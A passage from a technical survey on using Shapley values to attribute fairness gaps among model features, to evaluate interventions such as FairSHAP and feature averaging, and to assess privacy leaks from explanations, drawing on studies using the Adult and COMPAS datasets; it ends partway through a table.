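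An experiment applied this to the Adult dataset with four features, measuring how often the classifier correctly identifies people who earn more than $50,000. Every rate was divided by 0.5, the rate for random guessing. The result was 1.047 for men and 0.565 for women. The difference of 0.482 corresponds to a gap of about 24 percentage points.

| Feature | Contribution for men | Contribution for women | Share of the gap |
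|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.424 | −0.006 | 0.430 |
| Working hours | 0.257 | −0.023 | 0.281 |
| Years of education | 0.181 | 0.114 | 0.067 |
| Marital status | 0.185 | 0.481 | −0.296 |

The share for education was not statistically significant. Marital status narrowed the gap here, but it widened the gap most in the analysis by Datta and colleagues and contributed a lot to it in the analysis by Begley and colleagues. All three studies used Adult, but they differ in too many ways to attribute the disagreement to one cause. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues looked only at people with high incomes, left out occupation and relationship, and dropped missing features instead of filling them in. The finding that "marital status causes the gender gap in Adult" therefore applies to particular models and games rather than to the dataset.

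They also replaced the Shapley value with other rules that satisfy efficiency, symmetry and additivity. Age's share ranged from 0.409 to 0.817 across the four rules, including the Shapley value, that divide the same total of 0.482. Age had the largest share under every rule, so its ranking was more reliable than the size of its share.

### Variance and interactions

Ruess (2024), in *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects*, divides the variance of the model's output across the whole population. The worth of a coalition is

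v(S) = Var(E[f(X) | X_S])

which measures how much the expected output varies with the features in S. If a protected attribute defines two groups, its worth alone is p₀p₁ times the square of the gap. For equal groups and a gap of 0.12, that is 0.25 × 0.0144 = 0.0036.

The total variance in the lending example is 0.0216, which includes differences among applicants within each group. The shares of this variance, known as Shapley effects, are 0.0198 for x₁ and 0.0018 for the attribute. The attribute gets 8% of the variance but half of the conditional gap, although both calculations use conditional expectations. The table gives each player's percentage of the total under each game, assuming groups of equal size.

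| Quantity to divide | Value function | Share of x₁ | Share of the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.12 | Interventional | 100% | 0% |
| Gap of 0.12 | Conditional | 50% | 50% |
| 0.018 bits of information | Interventional | 100% | 0% |
| 0.018 bits of information | Redundant information | 50% | 50% |
| Variance of 0.0216 | Conditional | 92% | 8% |

The main advantage of Ruess's approach is that it can also score combinations of features. The Shapley-Owen effect of a pair, i and j, averages the following quantity over coalitions S that contain neither:

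v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

It is positive if the features matter more together than separately and negative if they overlap. Ruess motivates it with legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's account of a discrimination suit by Black women, which failed because the employer had hired women, although those women were white.

For example, suppose a lender approves white women and Black men but refuses Black women and white men, and the four groups are the same size. Women, men, Black applicants and white applicants all have an approval rate of 50%, so there is no gap by sex or by race to divide. Sex alone and race alone each explain none of the variance in approvals, but together they explain all of it, which is 1/4. Their interaction effect is therefore 1/4, which reveals the discrimination.

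A pair of features can affect the outcome even when its interaction effect is 0. Ruess considers a model with three independent yes-or-no inputs, each "yes" half the time. The output equals x₂ when x₁ is "yes" and x₃ when x₁ is "no". The interaction effect of x₂ and x₃ is 0, and Ruess concludes that the pair has no effect on the outcome, so the decision is "completely unbiased" with respect to it. But the pair alone has a value of 1/8, half of the output's variance. The interaction effect is 0 because combining the two features adds nothing beyond their separate effects.

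Ruess also argues that this is the only way to measure fairness if one accepts the axioms, but the same axioms produce every other division in the table.

### Causal paths as players

A feature's share of the gap can combine several causes that call for different responses. Pan and colleagues give the example of racial differences in COVID-19 outcomes. Unequal access to care may result from patients' economic status or from food insecurity, and each would require a different public health policy. The share assigned to access to care would not distinguish between these causes.

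Pan and colleagues therefore make the paths from the protected attribute to the prediction the players:

gap = the sum, over all paths, of each path's share

In the lending example, suppose two additive effects explain why group 1 has fewer steady jobs. Less schooling accounts for 30 of the 40 percentage points and discrimination by employers for the other 10. Dividing the gap among features gives 0.12 to x₁. Dividing it among paths gives 0.09 to the path through schooling and 0.03 to the one through employers.

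Some of these paths don't start with an effect of the protected attribute. For example, a person's birthplace may influence both their religion and their income. If a model uses income, its predictions can differ by religion even if religion has no effect on income. Earlier methods that follow only the attribute's effects miss this part of the gap, so their results may not add up to the total. Pan and colleagues include every path that creates a statistical association between the attribute and the prediction. They exclude paths on which two arrows meet at a common effect, because such a path creates no association by itself.

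The method can also handle a graph in which the direction of some arrows is unknown. It keeps a path if at least one set of directions that fits the data would let the path carry an association. Pan and colleagues report that their method accurately measured the paths' contributions on synthetic data, where the researchers control the causal relations. With real data, the graph can be wrong even when the shares add up to the gap. If an analyst left out discrimination by employers, for example, the path through schooling would receive the full 0.12.

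## What happens to the gap when a feature is removed or changed?

An organisation that has divided a gap among its model's features will usually want to reduce the gap next, and the feature with the largest share looks like the obvious one to remove. But a feature's share is not the amount by which the gap would fall without it. If v(S) is the gap that remains when only the features in S are known, removing feature i from the full set N lowers the gap by

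v(N) − v(N without i)

Deleting feature i while keeping all the others corresponds to its marginal contribution when it joins last. A feature joins last in 1/n of all orders of n features, so with ten features this contribution has a weight of one tenth in i's Shapley value. The rest of the value comes from orders in which i joins while other features are still missing.

### Three constructed games

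Each of these games has two features, x₁ and x₂, and uses made-up numbers. Removing x₁ leaves a gap of v({2}), and removing x₂ leaves a gap of v({1}).

| Game | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Gap without x₁ | Gap without x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant proxies | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Joint effect | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
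| Offsetting features | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.30 |

Removing one of two redundant proxies reduces the gap by only 0.02, because the other can produce almost the whole gap alone. A developer might expect the gap to halve, since Shapley values attribute half of it to each proxy.

When two features produce a gap jointly, their Shapley shares understate how much removing one of them would reduce it. Suppose a lender approves only applicants whose two yes-or-no features match. Each feature is "yes" for half of each group, but the features match for 65% of group 0 and 35% of group 1, so the approval gap is 0.30 and each feature's share is 0.15. Replacing either feature with random values makes the approval rate 50% in both groups, which removes the entire gap.

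The offsetting game is the most dangerous for a developer who removes or changes one feature at a time. Removing x₂ triples the gap, from 0.10 to 0.30. Removing x₁, which has by far the largest share, leaves the original gap the same size but puts the other group at a disadvantage.

A share does equal the removal effect when the features don't interact, as in a linear model with interventional values.

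Features can both overlap and reinforce each other in real data. *A preprocessing Shapley value-based approach to detect relevant and disparity prone features* (Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte, 2024) measures how strongly features in the COMPAS data are related to actual reoffending, on a scale from 0 to 1. Race alone scores 0.081 and the number of prior crimes 0.171, but together they score 0.208, less than the sum. Black defendants average 4.2 prior crimes and white defendants 2.3, so the two features partly carry the same information. Age category alone scores 0.075, but age and prior crimes together score 0.298, more than the sum. Pelegrina and colleagues suggest that the same number of prior crimes can call for different predictions at different ages.

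In a game between race and prior crimes, race would have a share of 0.059, but removing it would lower the total score by only 0.037. In a game between age and prior crimes, age would have a share of 0.101, and removing it would lower the total score by 0.127. Race and age are about equally informative alone, but removing age would lower the score by more than three times as much. These scores measure information about reoffending rather than a gap between groups, but shares and the effects of removal are calculated the same way for both.

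### Filling in values or retraining

The removal effects in the table assume that the developer handles a missing feature the same way the game does. Interventional and conditional games keep the model fixed, but a developer who deletes a feature usually retrains the model, which can then give more weight to the remaining features.

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, illustrate the difference with loans. In the past, clerks set each applicant's interest rate at a base rate, minus a salary term x₁, minus a race term z that favoured white applicants. A third feature, x₂, measures the wealth of the applicant's postcode. It is correlated with race, but the clerks ignored it. A model trained on all three features learns the clerks' rule:

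rate = base − x₁ − z

If the developer deletes race and retrains, the model becomes

rate = base − x₁ − r × x₂

where r is the correlation between race and postcode. To put numbers on this, let z be 1 for white applicants and −1 for everyone else, let the two groups be the same size and equally well paid, and let r be 0.8, with postcode measured in standard deviations. The original gap is 2 points. Filling in random values for race reduces it to 0, which is what the interventional game predicts. After retraining, the groups' average postcodes differ by 1.6 and the model gives them a weight of 0.8, so the gap is 1.28 points. Nearly two thirds of it has survived.

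Removal can also widen a gap. In *FairSHAP*, Zhu, Bian and You (2026) trained boosted decision trees with and without the protected attribute. On COMPAS, removing race raised the gap in positive predictions between racial groups from 0.144 to 0.207, a change several times larger than the variation between test runs. Removing sex from the same data lowered the gap between men and women from 0.155 to 0.108, and on Adult it made almost no difference (0.181 and 0.177). The rise for race resembles the offsetting game, but retraining also changed the rest of the model, so these figures can't show whether the original model's use of race had been keeping the gap smaller. Datta and colleagues (2016) also saw the disparity rise in some cases and fall in others after removing gender.

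A value function based on retraining would reflect how the model adjusts to a feature's removal. But its shares would still average over all orders of adding features, so they would differ from the effect of one removal. Retraining once without the feature and measuring the gap again tests that effect directly, and takes much less computation than evaluating the full game.

### Choosing features before training

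Some methods use Shapley shares to decide which features a model should receive. Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, set up two games, one for accuracy and one for discrimination. Both use only the data, so the shares don't depend on any particular classifier.

In the accuracy game, a coalition is worth the information about the real outcome Y that would be lost without it:

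v(S) = I(Y; X_S | A, X_R)

Here A is the protected attribute and R contains the features outside S. The worth of a coalition S is therefore the effect of removing S, but a feature's share is still not the effect of removing that feature alone. If two features are exact copies, the information they contain is lost only when both are removed. Each copy's share is half of that total loss, although a developer could delete one copy and lose nothing.

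In the discrimination game, a coalition's worth is the product of three quantities:

v(S) = SI(Y; X_S, A) × I(X_S; A) × I(X_S; A | Y)

The factor SI is the information about the outcome that the features and the protected attribute both contain. I(X_S; A) is the information the features contain about the attribute, and the last factor is that information among people with the same outcome. The product is 0 if the features are irrelevant to the outcome, unrelated to the attribute, or unrelated to the attribute once the outcome is known. A feature's overall score is its accuracy share minus α times its discrimination share, where the user chooses α.

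Khodadadian and colleagues calculated both shares for 5,334 Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute. The last column of the table, derived from their figures, gives the value of α at which a feature's score falls to 0.

| Feature | Accuracy share (thousandths) | Discrimination share (millionths) | α at which the score is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior crimes | 36.1 | 5.0 | 7,200 |
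| Length of stay in jail | 18.3 | 2.3 | 7,900 |
| Age | 17.9 | 6.1 | 2,900 |
| Gender | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2,500 |
| Type of charge | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1,200 |

The accuracy and discrimination shares are on such different scales that accuracy alone would determine the ranking at an α of 1 or 10. At an α of 3,000, an analyst who drops every feature with a negative score would drop age, gender and type of charge but keep prior crimes, which has the second-largest discrimination share. Comparing age with length of stay is more useful, because they contribute about equally to accuracy but age has more than twice the discrimination share.

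To check the shares, Khodadadian and colleagues trained a neural network with all five features, then retrained it five times, leaving out a different feature each time. Removing age or prior crimes produced the smallest difference between the groups' predictions, and removing gender or type of charge hardly affected the error. On synthetic data with five features, removing the feature with the largest discrimination share again reduced bias most. The shares identified good candidates for removal, at least in small datasets. The researchers removed only one feature at a time, so the experiments don't test removing a set of features selected by the combined score.

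The 2024 method from Pelegrina and colleagues also works before training, but it uses only one game. A coalition's value is its statistical dependence on the outcome, the measure used above for race, age and prior crimes. A protected attribute with a large share is "disparity prone", meaning a model trained on the data is likely to treat its groups differently. On COMPAS, prior crimes, age category and race had the largest shares, and sex had a very small one.

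Pelegrina and colleagues then trained neural networks and measured how much accuracy differed between groups. On COMPAS, ranking the attributes by their shares gave the same order as ranking them by these differences. But the comparison covers only age, race and sex, and two rankings of three items have a one-in-six chance of matching by luck. Adult provides better evidence, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across six attributes. The differences concern accuracy rather than rates of favourable decisions, and the study didn't test whether removing or changing a flagged feature would help.

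The method avoids training a model for every coalition. It took about 41 minutes on a laptop for the 256 coalitions in COMPAS and five hours for the 4,096 in Adult. It also calculates an interaction index for each pair of features, the same kind of quantity that Ruess used to detect discrimination against combinations of groups. On Adult, the index was negative for marital status and relationship, because knowing that someone is a husband or wife reveals that the person is married. When the index is negative, deleting only one of the two features will probably have little effect. The single game is simpler than the approach of Khodadadian and colleagues, but it can't distinguish a feature that predicts the outcome for reasons unrelated to the protected attribute from one that predicts it as a proxy for that attribute.

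### Adding a correction to an existing model

Begley and colleagues leave the features alone. In their 2020 method, the original model f stays fixed and a second model learns a correction δ:

corrected output = f(x) + δ(x)

The correction works on the log odds, so the corrected output is still a valid probability. A developer can train the correction with an existing fairness algorithm, such as adversarial training, in which another network learns to predict the protected attribute from the output and the correction learns to make this harder. The original model doesn't need retraining, so it can be a set of hand-written rules or a service that only returns predictions.

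This design uses the additivity axiom. Each feature's share of the gap in the corrected model equals its share in the original model plus its share in the correction, so a developer can see which features the correction used to close the gap.

On Adult, those features were sex, relationship and marital status. In the corrected model, the gap between men and women is small because sex and relationship have large shares that almost exactly offset those of marital status and other features, as in the offsetting game. If someone later deleted sex from the corrected model to comply with a ban on using it, the gap could return. The developer can instead train a correction that doesn't receive the protected attribute, but that correction may still use relationship to offset the other features.

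The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of corrections and of new models trained from scratch with the same adversarial algorithm. The protected attribute is sex in Adult and race in COMPAS. Each figure is the best test accuracy among the models that stayed within the limit, so a developer who trains only one model should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

| Largest gap allowed | Adult, new model | Adult, correction | COMPAS, new model | COMPAS, correction |
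|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 84.65 | 84.74 | 75.19 | 74.24 |
| 0.04 | 83.58 | 83.61 | 74.62 | 73.30 |
| 0.01 | 83.15 | 82.99 | 74.15 | 73.20 |

Reducing the allowed gap from 0.10 to 0.01 lowered accuracy by one to two percentage points. The correction did about as well as a new model on Adult and about one point worse on COMPAS. Its main advantage was stability. When Begley and colleagues required equalised odds on COMPAS with a gap of at most 0.005, the new adversarial model's accuracy fell to 53%, close to that of always predicting the same outcome, while the corrected model's accuracy stayed at 72%.

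### Removing direct use without strengthening proxies

Grabowicz and colleagues object to solutions of this kind. They want to remove the protected attribute's influence without changing the influence of any other feature, so that the model doesn't use the attribute or rely more on proxies to replace it. They call this increased reliance on proxies "induced discrimination".

Their method trains the model with the protected attribute included, then averages the attribute out:

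new output = E[f(x, Z′)]

Z′ is the attribute of a randomly drawn person. For each applicant, the program runs the model once for every possible value of the attribute, keeping the other features unchanged, and averages the outputs, weighted by how common each value is. In the loan example, the new rate is the base rate minus the salary term minus a constant. The postcode gets no weight, and the gap is 0 instead of 1.28.

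Under the interventional definition, the averaged model is the same as the original model with the protected attribute missing. The gap that remains is therefore exactly v(N without the attribute) in the interventional disparity game. This is one of the few interventions whose effect an analyst can read from the game, though the effect is given by a coalition's worth and not by a feature's share.

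Grabowicz and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data in which the outcome depended equally on x₁, x₂ and the protected attribute. As they increased the correlation between x₁ and the attribute, an ordinary model retrained without the attribute relied increasingly on x₁. The averaged model kept the influence of x₁ at its original level and had a smaller gap between groups.

In another simulation, the outcome depended only on x₂, which had a correlation of 0.5 with the protected attribute. Models trained to meet a fairness constraint began to use x₁, although it had no effect on the outcome. x₁ was correlated with the protected attribute, so the models could use it to offset the gap that x₂ produced. Begley's corrected model used sex and relationship in a similar way.

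The real-data tests used logistic regression on COMPAS, German Credit and Adult. Grabowicz and colleagues had exaggerated the racial bias in COMPAS by removing 500 Black defendants who did not reoffend from the data. Most of the competing fairness methods had a smaller demographic parity gap than the averaged model, but their accuracy was significantly lower. They also either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of a feature closely correlated with it. One would expect these results, because the methods have different goals. An organisation that must equalise approval rates would choose one of the competing methods, while one that must avoid direct discrimination and keep its other criteria unchanged has a reason to prefer averaging.

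The method also doesn't remove unfairness in the other features. Suppose past discrimination affected salaries, so that x₁ is skill plus z. If both groups are equally skilled, the original gap in interest rates is 4 points, and averaging out race reduces it to 2 points, which come from salary. Grabowicz and colleagues suggest correcting the salary figure in the same way before using it in the loan model, which would reduce the gap to 0. A lender first has to decide whether uncorrected salary is a legitimate basis for the decision.

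### Editing the training data

FairSHAP, the method that Zhu and colleagues developed, changes individual entries in the training data and then retrains the model. (A 2024 method with almost the same name, FairShap, gives different weights to whole training examples instead, as Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver (2024), in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by Means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting*, describe.)

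FairSHAP's target is "discriminative risk", the amount by which a person's output changes when only the protected attribute changes. If a model gives a woman a score of 0.60 and would give her 0.68 if the data recorded her as a man, her risk is 0.08. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Train a model on the original data.
2. Match each person with the most similar person in the other group who has the same recorded outcome.
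3. Divide the difference in discriminative risk between the two people among the features, using the matched person as the comparison input.
4. Wherever a feature's share is 0.05 or more, replace the person's value with the matched person's value.
5. Combine the edited groups and train a new model.

The protected attribute always gets a share of 0 in this game, because the risk compares both of its values no matter which one the person has. FairSHAP therefore edits other features, such as an occupation in which the model penalises women especially heavily.

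Zhu and colleagues' main theorem states how much the edits reduce one person's risk:

risk after = risk before − sum of the replaced features' shares + residual

The residual is the difference between the effect predicted from the shares and the actual effect of replacing a feature. For the gaps in the constructed games, the same formula gives a residual of 0.09 for replacing one redundant proxy and −0.15 for replacing one of the features with a joint effect.

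Zhu and colleagues prove that the residual becomes negligible when the matched people are very similar. But the proof requires a smooth model, and their main experiments use decision trees, whose outputs jump. On the Adult dataset, matched people were closer than random pairs (an average distance of 1.56 versus 3.98), but not obviously close enough to ignore the residual. The theorem also applies to people whose data has been edited under the original model, whereas FairSHAP trains a new one, so its success has to be judged by the experiments.

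The table shows the demographic parity gap for three versions of each model, averaged over five test runs, and the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Data and attribute | Original gap | Gap with attribute removed | Gap with FairSHAP | Accuracy change with FairSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, sex | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.030 | −0.2 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.155 | 0.108 | 0.133 | −0.9 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.144 | 0.207 | 0.134 | −0.6 |
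| Adult, sex | 0.181 | 0.177 | 0.156 | −0.3 |
| Adult, race | 0.103 | 0.097 | 0.085 | 0.0 |
| Credit card default, sex | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.0 |

FairSHAP lowered every gap in the table while changing at most 1.6% of the training data, whereas removing race widened the gap on COMPAS. But many of the improvements are small compared with the variation between runs. On German Credit, for example, the gap fell by 0.021, and the standard deviation was 0.035. The clearest improvement is for sex on Adult. For sex on COMPAS, removing the attribute gave a smaller gap and higher accuracy than FairSHAP did.

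Which entries are edited seems to matter. Zhu and colleagues also replaced about the same number of randomly chosen entries with those of matched people. This left the gap between men and women on the Adult dataset at 0.182, compared with 0.156 when they used Shapley values to choose the edits.

Discriminative risk measures only direct use of the attribute, so reducing it to zero wouldn't guarantee equal outcomes. Zhu and colleagues prove that the gap in average scores is at most the average risk plus the distance between the two groups' distributions of the other features. FairSHAP aims to reduce the risk, but among the people the model later scores, the two groups' other features still differ as much as before. This probably explains why FairSHAP has a modest effect on the gap compared with older methods that target it directly. Six years earlier, Begley and colleagues had reduced the same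 gap on Adult to 0.01 or less, with a larger loss of accuracy. The studies used different models and test procedures, so their accuracy figures are not directly comparable.

### How fairness constraints reorder the features

An explanation of the original model may no longer describe the model after such an intervention. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, measured how much the ranking of features changes. They trained four types of model on three datasets: urinary tract infections in young children, reoffending in COMPAS, and serious bleeding in patients taking anticoagulants. They then retrained each model with an algorithm that enforces equalised odds between Black and non-Black people.

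They ranked the features in each version by the average size of their SHAP values, then calculated the rank correlation between the two orders. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Model | Infections (7 features) | COMPAS (9 features) | Bleeding (210 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
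| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Logistic regression kept nearly the same order, while the neural networks changed most. The changes also differed by race. In the random forest for COMPAS, the correlation was 0.72 for Black defendants and 0.87 for all others, so one overall ranking would hide the larger change for the group the constraint was meant to protect.

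The constraint greatly reduced unfairness on COMPAS, where the largest difference in error rates between the groups fell from 0.31–0.40, depending on the model, to 0.03–0.07. The bleeding models already had nearly equal error rates between the groups, and their accuracy didn't change.

The lowest correlations should be read differently because those models performed worse after the constraint. The neural network for infections detected 53% of them before the constraint and only 1% after it. It met the fairness standard by predicting no infection for almost everyone, so its new ranking describes a model that no longer works. The COMPAS network's accuracy also fell, from 74% to 65%. Equalised odds did not make that loss unavoidable, because Begley and colleagues had reached about 74% in 2020 with a neural network, the same fairness algorithm and a similarly strict limit. Their figure is the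 best of many runs, which suggests that more tuning would have helped.

Anderson and Visweswaran describe some of the rankings as significantly different, but their evidence is only that a test couldn't rule out a correlation of 0, which doesn't establish a difference. With only seven features, even a correlation of 0.89 failed the strictest version of the test. The correlations are more informative than the test results. The study also doesn't report how much the rankings would change if the researchers retrained the same model without the constraint, so part of the reordering may be ordinary variation between training runs.

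A fairness constraint that works will probably change the order of features by importance, since the model has to rely less on some features or use others to offset them. If a hospital approved a model partly because its most important features made medical sense, it would need to repeat that check for each group after enforcing fairness, and confirm that the model still detects the disease.

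## What can Shapley explanations reveal about people's data?

A feature's share depends on the person's value for that feature, so someone who sees the share can sometimes work out the value. In a linear model with interventional shares, φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). Anyone who knows the coefficient βᵢ and the average μᵢ can solve for the person's value:

xᵢ = μᵢ + φᵢ/βᵢ

In the earlier example, income has a weight of 2 points per thousand dollars. If the average applicant earns $30,000, an income share of 20 points shows that this applicant earns $40,000, even if the explanation doesn't include that figure.

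The score alone reveals much less than the shares, which give each feature's contribution separately. With ten features, the score gives only the sum of the ten contributions, and many different applicants could have the same sum.

Features with a large influence are the easiest to recover. If the lender rounds every share to the nearest point, the share for income still determines the applicant's income to within $250. If age has a weight of 0.1 points per year, its rounded share determines the applicant's age only to within five years.

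Other models leak less. In the earlier example f = x₁x₂, each interventional share is always half the output, so the shares contain no information beyond the prediction.

### How the value function changes the leak

In the running example, where f = x₁ and the two features have a correlation of 0.8, the interventional share of x₂ is always 0. Its conditional share is 0.4x₂, and dividing by 0.4 gives x₂ exactly. A conditional explanation can therefore reveal a trait that the model doesn't use and that the lender may have collected only for the explanation.

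The interventional explanation still reveals something about x₂, because it reveals x₁. The best guess of x₂ is then 0.8x₁, and the standard deviation of the error is 0.6, compared with 1 without the explanation. Causal shares reveal the exact value of x₂ if the assumed graph has x₂ causing x₁, but not if x₁ causes x₂ or a hidden trait causes both.

When a protected attribute has two values, the sign of its share can reveal which group a person belongs to. In the Cohort Shapley analysis of COMPAS, race's share was positive for every Black defendant and negative for every White one, even though race was not an input to COMPAS.

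The value function also affects what an explanation discloses about features the model does use. One example is the model that approves only older applicants with high incomes. Suppose half of all applicants are older, half have high incomes, and the two traits are independent. A refused applicant could have any of the three other combinations of age and income. The table shows the shares attributed to age and income in each case, with a younger, low-income person as the baseline.

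| Refused applicant | Baseline shares | Interventional shares |
|---|---|---|
| Older, low income | 0 and 0 | 1/8 and −3/8 |
| Younger, high income | 0 and 0 | −3/8 and 1/8 |
| Younger, low income | 0 and 0 | −1/8 and −1/8 |

The interventional shares reveal the applicant's age group and income group. The baseline shares reveal only the refusal, but they don't help the applicant understand it.

A baseline explanation can instead expose the data of the person used for comparison. If the model is linear, an applicant who knows the income coefficient and their own income can work out the other person's income from the share attributed to income. A lender that uses a real customer as the baseline may therefore disclose that customer's data to every applicant who receives an explanation.

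### Facts that are harmless separately

Some facts reveal something private only in combination. Suppose A and B are independent yes-or-no facts, each "yes" for half the population, and a private fact Z is "yes" exactly when A and B differ. This relation is called exclusive or (XOR). Someone who learns only A or only B still has even odds of guessing Z, but someone who learns both knows Z.

A game can measure this with the disclosed facts as players and mutual information as the value function, v(S) = I(Z; X_S). Each fact alone is worth 0 bits and the pair is worth 1 bit, so each gets a share of half a bit. But publishing A alone would reveal nothing about Z, even though A's share is half a bit.

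If A and B were instead exact copies of Z, each would again get half a bit, but withholding B would protect nothing, whereas in the XOR case it protects Z completely. The shares therefore don't show what withholding one fact would achieve, just as they don't show whether removing a feature would close a gap. Checking each fact separately isn't enough either, because in the XOR case neither fact reveals anything about Z on its own, but the two together reveal it fully.

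### Inference from other people's explanations

The risk arises when somebody else obtains the explanation of a person's application, since applicants already know what they entered. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and distinguishes five ways an attacker can get one. In the case most relevant here, a customer shares a legitimate explanation or a thief steals it from storage.

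Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, warn that companies and customers may underestimate how sensitive explanations are and send them unencrypted. They tested the risk on explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM, using six real datasets and four types of model. Their attackers could query the service and had other people's Shapley values, but not those people's inputs.

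With 100 queries, an attacker who also had data on similar people reconstructed the hidden features with an average error of about 10%. An attacker without such data recovered at least 30% of the features, with an average error of about 14%. Oksuz and colleagues report that neural networks were generally the most vulnerable models in these tests, and that the attacks recovered important features more reliably than others, as expected from the rounding example.

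Commercial services usually estimate Shapley values by sampling, which adds random error. Luo and colleagues argue that the values still contain information about the inputs as long as they vary by more than the sampling error. The errors of 10% and 14% are harder to interpret without knowing how well an attacker could guess without an explanation, because a feature such as capital gains, which is 0 for most people, is easy to guess.

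In *Evaluation of Feature Inference Risk from Explainable AI metrics*, Toma and Kikuchi tested attacks that use Shapley values to infer people's feature values, using three datasets about income, bank marketing and credit card clients. The attacks did better than random guesses for all five types of model, and linear models were the most exposed. Toma and Kikuchi also proved that an attacker can recover feature values exactly if the model and the attack method are both linear and the attacker has more example records than there are features. In their experiments, some error remained when the attacker had few records, which they attribute to the use of sampled instead of exact Shapley values.

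Shapley values also leaked more than explanations from LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions around one person's input. Toma and Kikuchi used that model's coefficients as the explanation. One likely reason is that when the model being explained is linear, its coefficients are the same for everyone, so ideal LIME explanations would disclose nothing about an individual.

### Inferring race and sex

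An attacker may want to learn only one sensitive fact about a person. Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, tried to infer race and sex from four kinds of explanation on four datasets. GradientSHAP approximates Shapley values, and the other three are related methods that also score each feature. The attacker had a separate dataset of similar people whose race and sex were known.

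The table shows average F1 scores, which combine the share of the attacker's positive guesses that were right with the share of actual positive cases the attacker found. A perfect attack scores 1.

| Model being explained | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex included | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Race and sex excluded | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Leaving race and sex out of the model reduced the leak but did not stop it. Explanations leaked more than predictions did, and adding the predictions to the explanations did not increase the leak.

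These scores are less impressive than they look, because a high F1 score alone is weak evidence of a leak. About 85% of the people in Adult are white, so an attacker who labelled everyone there white would get an F1 score of 0.92 if white were the positive class. The averages cover several datasets, so they can't be compared directly with that number. The comparison with predictions is more informative than the scores alone.

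Duddu and Boutet also argue that the attack uses information the model has memorised about race and sex, because these attributes have low correlations with the other features. This can't be right when the model was trained without race and sex. Such a model's explanations depend only on the other features, so they can't contain more information about race than those features do. The low correlations don't rule out proxies, because each correlation coefficient involves only one of the other features. In the XOR example, each of the two facts has a correlation of 0 with the private fact, but together they determine it.

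The privacy risk remains when a person's features are secret but their explanation is not. An attacker can then use what the explanation reveals about the proxies to infer the person's race.

Explanations can also help an attacker learn whether someone's record was in the training data. If a clinic trained a model only on cancer patients, membership alone reveals a diagnosis. Oksuz and colleagues describe a 2024 attack on image classifiers that used seven explanation methods, including SHAP. When the attack wrongly flagged only 0.1% of non-members, it identified 2.2% to 3.7% of members. A version of the attack without explanations also beat older attacks by a wide margin, so explanations account for only part of its success.

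### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a published result. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set R of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ R]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.11 when ε = 0.1, and by at most about 2.72 when ε = 1. Someone who sees the result therefore learns little about whether a particular record had one value or another.

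The standard way to achieve this for a number is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at 0 and falls off equally on both sides. The scale of the noise is the number's sensitivity divided by ε. Sensitivity is the largest change in the number that altering one record could cause.

Datta and colleagues bounded the sensitivity of their influence measures. For one person's yes-or-no decision, a coalition's worth depends on an average of m outputs, one for each person in the reference data. Each output is 0 or 1, so changing one record changes the average by at most 1/m.

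| Published measure | Largest change from one record |
|---|---|
| A feature's influence on one person's outcome | 1/m |
| A feature's average influence on individual outcomes | 2/m |
| A feature's influence on a group's rate of positive decisions | 2/(size of the group) |
| A feature's influence on the gap between a group and everyone else | 2/(size of the smaller side) |

Combining the influences of coalitions into a Shapley value at most doubles the sensitivity. The Adult dataset has 32,561 people in this study, so even a sensitivity of 2/m, where m is the number of people, is about 0.00006, and the noise needed at ε = 1 is negligible.

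These bounds protect the people whose records fill in the missing features, but not the person whose decision is being explained, because the calculation keeps that person's record fixed. In the income example, if applicants earn between $0 and $200,000, changing the applicant's own income could change income's share by up to 400 points. Hiding that income with Laplace noise at ε = 1 would require a noise scale of 400 points, which is too much to make out a share of 20 points. Hiding almost everything about the applicant therefore also keeps the explanation from telling the applicant much about the decision.

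Differentially private training has the same limitation. It protects the people in the training data by adding noise while the model learns, but Oksuz and colleagues point out that it does not automatically protect a new applicant, whose data was not used in training.

### Why small groups need the most noise

A gap between groups is the difference between two averages, and one person affects a small group's average more. Changing one decision in a group of 311 people changes its approval rate by about 0.32 percentage points. In a group of 10,771, the change is less than 0.01 points. Hiding one person's effect therefore takes about 35 times as much noise in the smaller group.

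Datta and colleagues estimated the resulting loss of accuracy for reports on disparity in the Adult dataset. They defined the loss as the proportion of random draws, at ε = 1, in which the noise exceeded 0.005, the level above which they considered a result useless. The table compares their published figures with those their sensitivity formula gives for the group sizes.

| Group in the census data | People | Published loss | Loss by direct substitution |
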